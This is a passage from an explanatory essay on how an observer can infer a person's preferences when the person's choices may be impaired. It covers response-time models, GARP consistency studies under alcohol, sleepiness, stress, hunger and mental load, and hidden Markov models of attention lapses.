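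*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a training method in which small errors in estimating the response-time model do not bias the inferred rewards. But a tenfold change in the threshold b is not a small error, so the observer needs to estimate b separately for each internal state.

Slower physical responses can also be mistaken for weaker drift. Response times include the time it takes to read the menu and press a button, which some versions of the drift-diffusion model represent as a separate delay. If a hasty, drunk Nadia decides in 0.6 seconds and then fumbles with her phone for 59 seconds, her average time is almost the same as in the weaker-drift case. The observer has to account for this delay and let it change with drink. The whole distribution of times would help, because her times would cluster around 60 seconds if she were fumbling but vary widely if her drift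 were weak.

Weaker drift is the hardest case to interpret. Nadia's drift might fall to a tenth of its usual value because she cares a tenth as much about dinner, or because drink makes her ten times worse at working out which dinner she would enjoy. Both explanations predict the same choices and response times. So although response times can separate haste from a weaker preference, they can't separate a weaker preference from poorer use of evidence.

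In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give a method that doesn't require a particular model of noise and so is less sensitive to changes in speed. They start from the fact that even a clear majority of choices doesn't prove a preference. Suppose that, to Nadia, noodles are worth 1 unit more than kebabs on 60% of evenings and 4 units less on the other 40%. She usually orders noodles, but on average she values kebabs 1 unit more.

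To rule out such cases, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people decide faster when the options differ more in value. They cite evidence for this from comparisons of numbers, favourite colours, delayed payments and risky choices. In the example, Nadia's kebab orders would be noticeably quick. If p is the proportion of noodle orders, the observer can conclude that she prefers noodles, or is at least indifferent, when

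(1 − p)·F_kebab(t) ≤ p·F_noodles(t) for every time t.

Here F_kebab(t) is the proportion of her kebab orders that take no longer than t, and F_noodles(t) is the same for noodles. So the test requires that, within any time limit, she has made at least as many noodle orders as kebab orders. If the Boltzmann rule or a standard drift-diffusion model is correct, this test always identifies the preferred option, given enough data.

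The test gives the same result if drink doubles every response time. The observer should apply it to drunk and sober orders separately, since the same response time can mean different things in the two states. The test shows the direction of Nadia's preference but not its strength, and it can go wrong if drink makes her impulsive. If she often taps the first item on the menu without thinking, and that item is a kebab, these quick orders will look like signs of a strong preference for kebabs.

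Mindermann and Armstrong's argument also applies to response times, because a planner could produce any combination of choices and times. The observer therefore always has to assume some link between speed and value.

Researchers can investigate weaker drift with a task that has a known right answer, such as judging which of two screens is brighter. If Nadia's drift falls tenfold in this task too, poorer use of evidence could explain the whole change in her dinner orders. If it hardly falls, she probably cares less about noodles when drunk. This assumes that drink affects her judgements of brightness and dinner equally, and that she tries just as hard to get the brightness right.

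## What do experiments show about choices under alcohol, tiredness, hunger, stress and mental load?

If alcohol adds random error to Nadia's choices, they should contradict each other more often. If it only changes what she wants, she may choose differently but just as consistently. Researchers have studied several kinds of temporary impairment this way, by giving people a long series of choices and comparing how often impaired and unimpaired people contradict themselves.

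In the studies described below, people who were drunk, sleepy, stressed, hungry or busy remembering a number were about as consistent in their choices as anyone else. Other experiments found that tired or distracted people reason worse and use information differently. Both findings can be right, because a test for contradictions detects only some kinds of error.

### How to catch a contradiction

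Suppose Nadia spends €24 on party snacks on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Monday, dumplings cost €1 and spring rolls €2, and she buys 4 dumplings and 10 rolls. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 9 dumplings and 6 rolls.

| | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's snacks | €24 | €18 |
| Tuesday's snacks | €21 | €24 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's snacks and had €3 left to buy more, so she seems to prefer Monday's selection. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's snacks and had €6 left, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. If she would always rather have more snacks than fewer, no stable preference fits both purchases.

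The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one. When someone buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁, her choice reveals that she likes x₁ at least as much as any other bundle x that costs no more, meaning any x with p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x. These comparisons can form a chain, from x₁ to x₂ to x₃ and so on. If a chain leads from one purchase to another, GARP requires that the first was not strictly cheaper than the second when she bought the second. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* gives the formal version along with Afriat's theorem, by which choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced them all. Choices that satisfy GARP are called GARP-consistent.

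One slip in 50 choices can be enough to violate GARP, so researchers also measure how bad the violations are. *Economic rationality under cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2018) explains several of these measures. To calculate the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), researchers shrink every budget by the same proportion until no contradictions remain. A perfectly consistent person scores 1 because their budgets don't need to shrink. With slightly less than €21 on Monday, Nadia couldn't have afforded Tuesday's snacks, so her CCEI is 21/24, or 0.875.

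The Houtman–Maks index (HMI) is the largest number of choices that are consistent with each other, which for Nadia is one out of two. The money pump index measures how much a trader could make from her inconsistency. The trader could buy Monday's snacks at Tuesday's prices and Tuesday's snacks at Monday's prices for €39 in total, then sell them to her for the €48 she was willing to pay, making a profit of €9, or 19% of her spending.

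These measures can disagree. The HMI gives a contradiction worth one cent the same weight as one worth €9, while the CCEI depends only on the contradiction that is most costly to remove.

Many experiments replace the snacks with money. In a task developed by Choi and colleagues in 2007, participants divide points between two accounts, and the computer pays out one of them at random. The price of points in each account changes from round to round. Putting everything in the cheaper account gives the highest expected payment, and putting equal numbers of points in both removes all the risk. The choices show both how consistent people are and how much risk they take.

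### Five kinds of impairment

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, tested people at a bar and measured their blood alcohol. People well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people. They also did about as well on the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one prize to another, you should prefer a lottery ticket for the first prize to an otherwise identical ticket for the second.

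People at a bar decide for themselves how much to drink. If those who drank most were unusually consistent when sober, alcohol could have made their choices less consistent than before, but no less consistent than everyone else's. Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, describe this selection as a notorious obstacle to studying alcohol.

In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) used a questionnaire to find people who were most alert in the morning or in the evening. They invited each of them to a session at a randomly assigned time, either 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. Of the 202 participants, 114 came at a time that suited them and 88 at a time that didn't. The two groups were about equally likely to turn up, so the bad times don't seem to have put off a particular kind of person. Those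 tested at a bad time reported feeling sleepier.

Each participant made 50 allocations. The CCEI was above 0.9 for 83% of the people tested at a bad time and 78% of the others, and the two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.78).

Drichoutis and Nayga gave 178 students a number to remember during each task, with eight digits for 87 of them and one digit for the other 91. The longer number lowered the proportion of correct answers from 56% to 39% for multiplication and from 92% to 86% for addition, but it did not affect clicking a button, which needed no reasoning. Over 60 allocations, however, the average CCEI was 0.939 with the long number and 0.927 with the short one, and the groups did not differ significantly on any other measure of consistency.

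Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Cortisol meets GARP*, caused stress by asking people to hold one hand in ice-cold water for up to 90 seconds, while a comparison group used warm water. In the first experiment, with 100 participants, the choices began 20 minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol should be near its peak. Cortisol had risen by 47% in the stressed group, but that group's average CCEI was 0.95, against 0.94 in the comparison group.

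Some effects of stress, such as a faster heartbeat, pass within minutes. Cettolin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 104 new participants started choosing immediately. The two groups were again about equally consistent over all 50 choices, but the stressed group was slightly more consistent over the first ten (average CCEI of 0.99 against 0.98, p = 0.01). The researchers suggest that stress may briefly improve consistency.

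That is weak evidence, because a different test of the same ten choices gave p = 0.26 and ten choices are too few to catch many errors. When Drichoutis and Nayga simulated people who chose at random, 66% had a CCEI of at least 0.95 after ten choices, compared with 0.004% after 60.

Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, tested the same people hungry and fed. Participants came to the laboratory twice after fasting for 12 hours, and on one visit they got sandwiches before making their choices. To check the food's effect, the researchers measured an enzyme in saliva that rises after eating. Among the 46 of 57 participants included in the analysis, they found no effect of hunger on three measures of consistency.

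The researchers left out 11 people, including three who had chosen so randomly that the researchers couldn't estimate their attitude to risk. If hunger had made those three careless, leaving them out would have removed some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

Only Drichoutis and Nayga tested whether their participants were thinking less well. Castillo and colleagues showed that their participants felt sleepy, Cettolin and colleagues showed that cortisol rose, and Shabat-Simon and colleagues showed that fasting changed the saliva readings. A person can be hungry or stressed without being impaired, so the other experiments may have found no loss of consistency because their participants were barely impaired.

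The states tested were also mild. A 12-hour fast amounts to skipping breakfast, and Castillo and colleagues studied ordinary sleepiness rather than a sleepless night because it is closer to daily life. These results are weak evidence about how someone chooses after 30 hours awake.

### How large a fall in β could these tests miss?

Some of these results are precise enough to rule out large effects, though failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. The table gives the average CCEI in three of the experiments, with rough 95% intervals for the difference between groups, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

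| Experiment | Impaired group | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory load | 0.939 | 0.927 | +0.012 (−0.014 to +0.038) |
| Stress, after 20 minutes | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 (−0.02 to +0.04) |
| Stress, immediately | 0.962 | 0.950 | +0.012 (−0.013 to +0.037) |

In all three, the impaired group scored slightly higher. Impairment could still have lowered the average by one or two hundredths, but probably not by much more.

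Nadia's snacks illustrate what this means for β. Suppose the value of a purchase is the average of the logarithms of the two quantities, so she does best by spending half her money on each snack. With the prices above, she contradicts herself only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper snack on both days. If she follows the Boltzmann rule, the share she spends on each snack has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1 + β/2, so we can calculate how often she contradicts herself.

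| β | Spends under a third on the cheaper snack on a given day | Does so on both days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6% | 0.31% |
| 18 | 6.5% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 0 (random) | 33% | 11% |

We can learn almost nothing from two purchases, because even a random chooser usually avoids a contradiction. But 50 budgets give us 1,225 pairs of choices to check. Halving β from 20 to 10 makes this contradiction about five times as common, and halving it from 8 to 4 makes the contradiction about twice as common.

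In the first stress experiment, stressed participants averaged 71 violations and the others 90. People varied enormously, but the top of a rough 95% interval is only about 60% more violations in the stressed group than in the comparison group. So stress is unlikely to have halved everyone's β in this task, let alone cut it to a tenth, as drink does in the example of Nadia's dinners. A 10% fall is quite possible, since it would produce only about a third more violations, and so is a large fall in a few people.

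The arithmetic results in the memory experiment suggest that we should expect only a small fall in β. Participants picked each answer from 16 buttons, only one of which was correct. Under the Boltzmann rule, with all the wrong buttons treated as equally bad, the long number lowered β by about 23% for multiplication and 12% for addition. If it lowered β by a similar amount for the budget choices, the experiment could easily have missed the change.

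Drichoutis and Nayga are more confident than this, arguing that their sample was large enough to detect even small effects, including a difference of one choice in the HMI. But their calculation assumed a standard deviation of 2 to 2.4, taken from an earlier study with 25 choices per person. In their own data, with 60 choices per person, the standard deviation was over 6. With that much variation, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2.6 choices or more.

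The hunger experiment is even less precise. On one index, where 0 means perfect consistency, participants averaged 0.05 when hungry and 0.07 when fed. A rough interval for hunger's effect runs from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.03, so hunger could have made people around 40% more inconsistent. Shabat-Simon and colleagues say they can't conclude that hunger has no effect, and suggest that their participants may have been too consistent in both sessions for a difference to show.

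The budget task may also be too easy to reveal impairment. In the memory experiment, students correctly recalled the eight-digit number after 37% of the budget choices but only 9% of the multiplications. Drichoutis and Nayga take this as a possible sign that the budget task put little extra strain on memory. The budget choices also had no time limit, so students under load could compensate by thinking for longer. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment under time pressure.

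### Consistent choices can still be bad ones

GARP can't detect a systematic error that affects every choice in the same way. Someone who puts all her points into the blue account every time never violates GARP, but she wastes money whenever the blue account is more expensive. Someone who wrongly believes that the blue account pays out 80% of the time can also satisfy GARP.

In the memory experiment, 34% of allocations with the long number and 33% with the short one were worse than an equal split, since they carried more risk and had a lower expected payment. Castillo and colleagues also found that participants made this mistake about a third of the time, and being tested at a bad time of day made no significant difference.

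To account for these mistakes, Cettolin and colleagues used a stricter version of the CCEI. They added a mirror image of every choice to the data, with the prices and amounts in the two accounts swapped. Each account is equally likely to pay out, so the mirror image is the same gamble as the original. Anyone who puts more points in the more expensive account therefore contradicts her own mirror image. In the first stress experiment, the stricter version lowered the average score to 0.90 for stressed participants and 0.88 for the others. Stress still seemed to do no harm, but both groups chose less well than their ordinary CCEI scores suggest.

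GARP consistency also does not require much thought. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, a worm with 302 neurons can behave like a consistent consumer. A tired person who falls back on a simple habit may also choose consistently.

A preference shift can also go unnoticed if we test sober and drunk choices separately. Suppose Nadia was sober when she bought Monday's snacks and drunk when she bought Tuesday's. The two purchases contradict each other, but neither violates GARP on its own. Similarly, if she made 50 choices sober and 50 drunk, each set could satisfy GARP even though she wanted different things in each state.

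We could test whether a person's preferences shift between states by pooling her choices from both. If they do, choices made in different states should contradict each other more often than choices made in the same state. Random error would also produce contradictions within a state. The hunger experiment would suit this test because the same people made 50 allocations in each session.

### Changes in attitudes to risk

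Most of these experiments also measured risk-taking, and the results vary. Castillo and colleagues found that people tested at a bad time of day, when they were sleepier, took more risk. They estimated the smallest certain payment each person would accept in place of various gambles. As a share of a gamble's expected value, this payment was 4.4 percentage points higher for the sleepy group. Castillo and colleagues conclude that sleepiness changed people's preferences without making them less rational.

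In the stress and memory experiments, the groups took similar amounts of risk. Drichoutis and Nayga point out that this differs from earlier work, in which people who had to remember something became more cautious. Burghart and colleagues found that at low levels of blood alcohol, women avoided risk more than men did, but women with higher levels tolerated more risk. Men's attitudes didn't vary with their blood alcohol.

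These differences may partly come from random error. Suppose drink makes Nadia's choices more random, lowering β from 2 to 0.2, but doesn't change her attitude to risk. She can have €10 for certain or a lottery ticket that is worth 1 unit less to her. She takes the lottery 12% of the time when sober and 45% when drunk, so a researcher who looked only at the percentages might conclude that drink makes her fond of risk. If the lottery were worth 1 unit more to her than the €10, she would take it 88% of the time when sober and 55% when drunk, and the researcher might conclude that drink makes her cautious. Two experiments with different lotteries could therefore find opposite effects on risk-taking from the same fall in β.

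Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne tested whether this explanation holds for mental load in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference* (2018). They gave people a demanding memory task alongside choices about risk, delayed rewards and strategic games, and fitted a model that separated changes in preferences from changes in consistency. In all three areas, load made choices less consistent but didn't systematically shift preferences.

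The two methods measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Drichoutis and Nayga's. A fitted model uses every choice, so it can detect a small rise in random error that produces few contradictions. But it also depends on assumptions about how people value the options. If load made people switch to a simple rule that the model didn't include, the estimate of random error could include the effect of that rule. GARP avoids this problem because it allows any utility function with the right general shape.

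Random error is a less convincing explanation for the results on sleepiness. When the prices of the two accounts changed, sleepy people moved their points towards the cheaper account more strongly than the others did, as people who mind risk less would. Carelessness should have made them respond less to the prices.

There are still two reasons for caution. First, when Castillo and colleagues looked only at people with a CCEI close to 1, the sleepy group still took more risk, but the difference was no longer significant. They plausibly attribute this to the smaller sample. Second, people who don't mind risk may satisfy GARP more easily because they put everything into one account, so the sleepy group's greater willingness to take risks might have hidden some extra carelessness. This is less likely given that Cettolin and colleagues found almost no correlation between risk-taking and consistency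 in their own data.

The hunger experiment is harder to interpret. Participants chose a lottery over a certain sum 32% of the time when hungry and 31% of the time when fed. Shabat-Simon and colleagues based their claim that hunger makes people seek risk on differences between people within the hungry session. Those whose saliva readings suggested greater hunger responded more strongly to a lottery's expected value (the average amount it would pay). In the fitted model, the strength of this response was 0.17 for people whose readings were two standard deviations from the average in the hungrier direction, and 0.07 for people equally far in the other direction.

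That number works much like β. The result could therefore mean that hungrier people like risk more, or that they pay closer attention to what the lotteries are worth. The saliva readings are also an uncertain measure of hunger, since they didn't correlate with how hungry people said they were. Shabat-Simon and colleagues attribute this mismatch to unreliable self-reports.

### More evidence on alcohol

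Other alcohol studies measured what people chose but not whether their choices contradicted each other. In *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each of ten lottery tickets. Someone who dislikes risk will sell a ticket for less than its expected value. On average, participants gave up 7.4%, 2.7% and 7% of the expected value in the three treatments, and the researchers regard these differences as minor.

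*Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity* reports on 100 people with different blood alcohol levels who chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. Those with higher levels chose the unknown odds more often (p = 0.03). This could be a change in preference, but someone who has stopped thinking about the odds would also be less bothered by not knowing them.

The same people estimated their own blood alcohol, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with the measured levels. Drinkers therefore seem to have a rough idea of how much alcohol is in their blood. Ravi and his friend differed in whether they foresaw how badly they would choose after a party. The correlation is some evidence about that kind of foresight, but it doesn't show whether drinkers can predict how alcohol will affect their decisions.

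Bregu and colleagues studied alcohol in a controlled laboratory experiment, where differences between people who choose to drink and those who don't are less of a problem. People with more alcohol in their blood cooperated more in strategic games and gave more in the dictator game, where one person decides how to share a sum of money with another. Random error alone could produce the extra giving, because if a sober person usually keeps nearly everything, almost any mistake will make her give more. To tell generosity from error, we would need to know whether the drinkers gave similar amounts each time, and whether they gave less when giving became more expensive.

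### Worse reasoning and different use of information

Evidence of impairment is clearer in tasks that require more thought. Castillo and colleagues describe earlier experiments on people tested at a bad time of day. Dickinson and McElroy found that such people did worse at guessing games, in which players have to work out what others will guess. Bodenhausen found in 1990 that such people relied more on stereotypes when judging others.

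A sleepy person might therefore allocate points as consistently as usual but think fewer steps ahead in a game, or form a less accurate belief about a stranger. Her planning depth or her beliefs would have changed while her β for simple choices stayed about the same, so a single measure of "decision quality" couldn't describe all of these effects.

People can also use information differently and still make about equally good decisions. In *The effects of total sleep deprivation on Bayesian updating* (2008), Dickinson and Drummond tested the same people when rested and after a night without sleep. Participants had to combine what they already knew about the odds with new evidence. After losing sleep, they gave less weight to the new evidence, but their final choices were no less accurate.

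Suppose Nadia thinks there is an 80% chance that the noodle shop is open. She then sees that its lights are off, which is four times as likely if the shop is closed as if it is open. If she uses this evidence fully, her odds that the shop is open fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. If she is tired and gives the evidence half its proper weight, her odds fall only to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Tiredness therefore makes her more likely to set out for the shop, though she likes noodles no more than when she is rested. An observer who assumed that she used the evidence fully would overestimate how much she wants noodles.

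### When the circumstances change instead

People may also choose differently because their circumstances have changed. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, surveyed low-income households in the United States and randomly assigned each one to answer before or after payday. One might expect being short of money to cause stress and distraction, and so to worsen decisions.

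Before payday, people were more present-biased about money, meaning they gave more weight to getting it immediately. But they weren't more present-biased about when to do a task that required effort. If a lack of money had made people more impatient in general, or less able to think ahead, both kinds of choice should have changed.

The researchers attribute the difference to liquidity, or how much cash people had available. Someone with an empty bank account and a bill due on Thursday has a good reason to prefer $50 today to $60 next month. She may have the same preferences and choose just as well as she does after payday, but an observer who didn't know about the bill might conclude that she is impatient or that worry has impaired her judgement.

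## How can a model detect an impaired state that it cannot observe?

The researchers in these experiments knew who was sleepy, stressed or hungry because they had arranged or measured it. An observer with only a record of Nadia's orders must infer her state from them. This is sometimes possible because impairment tends to last. Several mistakes close together therefore suggest a state such as tiredness rather than carelessness at a constant rate, which would scatter them.

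### Inferring the state from a run of choices

A hidden Markov model assumes that the agent is always in one of a few states that the observer can't see, and that the agent chooses differently in each state. The chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

Suppose Nadia orders dinner every night, and noodles are worth 1 more to her than a kebab. She is usually focused (β = 2) but has spells of insomnia, during which she picks at random (β = 0). From one night to the next she has a 95% chance of staying in the same state, so a spell lasts 20 nights on average. The observer knows all this and starts out 90% sure that she is focused.

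On the first night she orders a kebab. She does this with probability 0.12 when focused and 0.5 when lapsed, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she is focused falls to

(0.9 × 0.12) / (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.68.

Her state may change before the next order, so the observer starts the second night with a probability of 0.95 × 0.68 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.66. A second kebab order lowers it to 0.32.

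| Night | Order | Probability of focus before the order | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kebab | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Kebab | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Noodles | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Noodles | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Two noodle orders don't fully restore the observer's confidence, because she orders noodles half the time even when she picks at random.

If every order had an independent 10% chance of being a lapse, the probability that she was focused would be 0.68 for each kebab order, however many came in a row. The hidden Markov model instead uses evidence from one night to estimate her state on the next. It can also revise its estimates for earlier nights. After the second kebab, the probability that she was focused on the first night falls from 0.68 to 0.38. This correction is useful to someone analysing an old record, but it comes too late for a robot that has to react to each order at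 once.

In practice, the observer also has to estimate β and the switching probabilities. A common method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between using the current estimates to calculate how likely each state was at each choice and updating the estimates, with each choice weighted by those probabilities. An order with a 38% chance of coming from the focused state therefore gets a weight of 0.38 when the observer estimates what Nadia likes.

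### Evidence from mice and people

Some of the best evidence that such states exist comes from *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022). It analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen, and earned water for correct answers. In each hidden state, the model could give different weights to the pattern, a general bias towards one side, the mouse's previous choice and the previous pattern's position.

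A model with three states fitted well. In the engaged state, mice relied mainly on the pattern. In the left-biased and right-biased states, they tended to turn the wheel in that direction whatever they saw. The median mouse stayed engaged for about 24 trials at a time, left-biased for about 13 and right-biased for about 12. If lapses occurred independently in 20% of trials, the average run of lapses would be only 1.25 trials. Mice switched states at least once in 83% of the 90-trial sessions, so the states don't just reflect good and bad days.

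The three-state model fitted new data better than the independent-lapse model for every mouse, and its predictions were 2.8% more accurate on average. This gain adds up over many choices. For one mouse, 900 test trials were about 10²⁴ times more likely under the three-state model. Adding a fourth or fifth state improved the predictions slightly, so the results don't show that there are exactly three states. A model in which the mice's strategy drifted gradually did worse for all 37 mice.

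The evidence for people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently. A model with two or three persistent states beat the independent-lapse model for 24 of them. On average, a set of 500 trials was about 90 times more likely under the two-state model than under the independent-lapse model. But people paid attention to the dots in both states, and the main difference between the states was whether people leaned towards answering "more" or "less". The result therefore shows that people's biases come and go, but not that people alternate between focusing and choosing at random. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* describes a similar alternation between relying on the stimulus and relying on recent choices.

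Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, tested a model with an engaged state and a random one on four existing datasets from people and animals. Letting lapses persist significantly improved the fit in two of them. The median improvement ranged from 0.16% to 1.21%, although the fit improved much more for a few individuals. In two datasets, the estimated β for engaged choices rose once the model separated out the lapses. Assuming a constant rate of lapses can therefore make people look less precise than they are when paying attention.

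Earlier studies that assumed people used one decision strategy throughout found that depressed people responded less to rewards. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) allowed for lapses and found no significant difference in how strongly depressed and healthy people responded to rewards while engaged, but the depressed group was engaged less often in the last quarter of the task. Depressed people may therefore care about the rewards as much as healthy people do but spend less time acting on them. Patients with worse concentration, as rated by clinicians, also had lower engagement scores, though this link was significant only in the first three quarters of the task (p = 0.09 in the last).

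### Adding response times

In *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, Bian, Guo and Wang (2025) inferred the hidden state from both choices and response times. They analysed data from 153 people with depression and 31 healthy controls in the same clinical study. On each of 100 trials, participants judged whether a cartoon face had a short or long mouth. The two lengths were hard to tell apart, and correct answers for one earned rewards three times as often as correct answers for the other.

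The model has two states, each with its own version of the drift-diffusion process described earlier. When someone is engaged, the evidence drifts towards the answer they have learned to expect more reward from. When they lapse, the evidence has no drift, so they guess. The estimated threshold was also much lower for lapses (0.54 against 1.34), so guesses were faster than engaged answers.

| | Depressed patients | Healthy controls |
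|---|---|---|
| Correct when engaged | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when lapsed | 52% | 46% |
| Chance of staying engaged on the next trial | 99.15% | 99.22% |
| Chance of returning from a lapse on the next trial | 11% | 21% |

The model separates good performance from guessing but is much less informative about how long lapses last. The 95% confidence interval for a control's chance of returning from a lapse runs from almost 0 to over 99%. The estimates in the table imply that lapses last about nine trials on average for patients and five for controls, whereas the earlier model, which used only choices, implied about 36 and 77. Bian and colleagues conclude that patients were less engaged overall, but the two groups' switching probabilities did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

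Simulations show more clearly what response times add, because the true states are known. The joint model identified these states more accurately than a model that used only choices, which was right about 80% of the time, and a model that assumed everyone was always engaged, which was right about 65% of the time. But Bian and colleagues generated the data from the joint model, so the comparison shows how well that model works when its assumptions are true.

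### When a low β means that the model is wrong

The studies so far inferred states after the experiment was over, but a robot moving around people has to estimate β as it goes. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The robot models the person as following the Boltzmann rule and trying to reach a known destination by the shortest route. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each step the person takes, it multiplies each probability by how likely that step was under that β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Between steps, it makes them slightly more equal so that older evidence counts for less.

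Suppose the person walks around a coffee spill that the robot can't detect. Each step is a choice between two directions, and the robot considers only β = 2 and β = 0.2, starting with equal probabilities. If three steps in a row each seem 1 worse than the alternative, the odds are about 54 to 1 that β is 0.2. But the person is walking sensibly, and the robot would infer a high β if it could detect the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, not as a measure of the person's rationality.

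When β falls, the robot predicts a wider range of movements and leaves more room. Fisac and colleagues tested this by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated quadcopter. When people had no spill to avoid and the robot knew their destination, updating β worked about as well as fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people had to avoid a spill, updating β kept the quadcopter further from them than either fixed value and got it to its goal sooner. When people headed for a destination the robot didn't know about, updating β saved several seconds without bringing the quadcopter noticeably closer to them.

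The robot can also infer β and the destination together. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) does this and allows both to change over time, which helps if the person switches between destinations on the robot's list. If she heads for a destination that isn't on the list, she will still look irrational.

The quadcopter only needs to avoid the walker, so the reason for a low β hardly matters. But the reason is important to an observer who wants to know her preferences, because her detour is good evidence that she dislikes stepping in coffee, and lowering β gives less weight to the steps that reveal this.

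### The circularity problem

In the mouse experiment, the side with the pattern was correct whatever the mouse did. Nadia's dinner has no correct answer that the observer can look up, so her kebab orders look like mistakes only because the observer thinks she prefers noodles.

If an observer labels choices as impaired because they contradict an inferred preference, and then ignores those choices, no behaviour can correct that preference. Suppose the observer decides that Nadia prefers noodles, uses this to identify her lapses, and ignores the choices she made while lapsed. If she comes to prefer kebabs and orders ten in a row, the model from the start of this section gives a probability of less than 2% that she was focused for the tenth. The observer ignores that order, and would do the same with the next hundred.

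Inferring the preference and the states together can avoid this. Suppose the observer considers two possibilities, that noodles are worth 1 more to Nadia than kebabs or 1 less, and keeps the rest of the model the same. Ten kebab orders in a row then favour a preference for kebabs by about 2,400 to 1. The odds would be 485 million to 1 if the observer assumed that she was always focused, so allowing for lapses greatly weakens the evidence, but it still favours the correct preference. Lapses are a poor explanation for the ten orders because someone picking at random would choose kebabs ten times in a row less than once in a thousand attempts.

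This solution depends on lapses being random, but the mice's errors were biased towards one side. Suppose Nadia orders one dish 88% of the time in one state and the other dish 88% of the time in the other. She may prefer either dish and usually order the other when impaired, and both accounts predict the same ordering patterns. If she is equally likely to switch between states in either direction, only the observer's initial 90% confidence that she was focused on the first night distinguishes the accounts. However many orders the observer sees, the evidence can never favour one account over the other by more than 9 to 1.

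A hidden Markov model could still detect when Nadia switched between these patterns, but her orders wouldn't show which pattern was the impaired one. Researchers have given similar hidden states different names. In *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics*, animals choose uniformly at random in one hidden state, as Nadia does when she lapses, but the researchers call it exploration. Trying things at random can be a sensible way to learn. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, the hidden states represent how motivated a monkey is to pursue rewards, so a monkey that turns down several in a row may simply want them less.

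### Evidence from outside the choices

To avoid the circularity, the observer needs evidence about Nadia's state that doesn't depend on what she ordered, such as how long she has been awake. Suppose she is focused 99% of the time after a good night's sleep but only 30% of the time after a sleepless night. If she orders a kebab and the observer still thinks she prefers noodles, the probability that she was focused is 96% after a good night and 9% after a sleepless one. If she orders kebabs just as often after good nights as after bad ones, lack of sleep can't explain the kebabs, and the observer should reconsider what she prefers.

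Direct evidence that time awake predicts these hidden states in people is hard to find. The closest evidence is from *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, which combined a hidden Markov model with the drift-diffusion model and found that rats' decision-making changed with the time of day.

Physiological signals can also help detect an impaired state. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that a mouse's arousal and movements predict its performance state. The study deliberately covered a wide range of arousal, from drowsiness to running on a wheel. A physiological signal can confirm that the agent's state has changed, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the agent is choosing worse. Pupil size, for example, may indicate exploration as well as inattention.

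**Response times** are easy to collect. Ashwood and colleagues fitted their model to choices alone, then found that response times differed between engaged and disengaged states in all 37 mice. Li and colleagues found in two datasets that low engagement went with unusually fast and unusually slow responses. Neither model had used response times to infer these states, so the results support the inferences. Bian and colleagues also found fast lapses, but this evidence is less independent because their model used response times to identify lapses. A fast kebab order could still mean either a lapse or a strong preference.

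The observer could also give Nadia **questions with known answers**. Suppose she answers easy two-option questions correctly 98% of the time when focused and 50% of the time when lapsed. After her first kebab order, the probability that she was focused was 0.68. If she immediately gets three questions right, that probability rises to 0.94, and the observer should treat the kebab order as stronger evidence of what she prefers. If she gets two of the three wrong, the probability falls below 0.01.

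Doing badly on one task doesn't always mean doing badly on another, as Drichoutis and Nayga found with arithmetic and budget choices. Bian and colleagues compared their patients' engagement scores with performance on the flanker task, a test of attention in which people respond to a target and ignore the symbols around it. More engaged patients were less accurate (a correlation of −0.46). Bian and colleagues suggest that the two tasks measure different processes. The result is a reason not to treat "engagement" as a general measure of attention.

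The best test questions, like the best anchor choices, are therefore close to the real choice. The delivery app could offer Nadia the same noodles from the same shop for €10 or €12. Unless she has a reason to pay more, choosing the €12 noodles would be a mistake whether she prefers noodles or kebabs.

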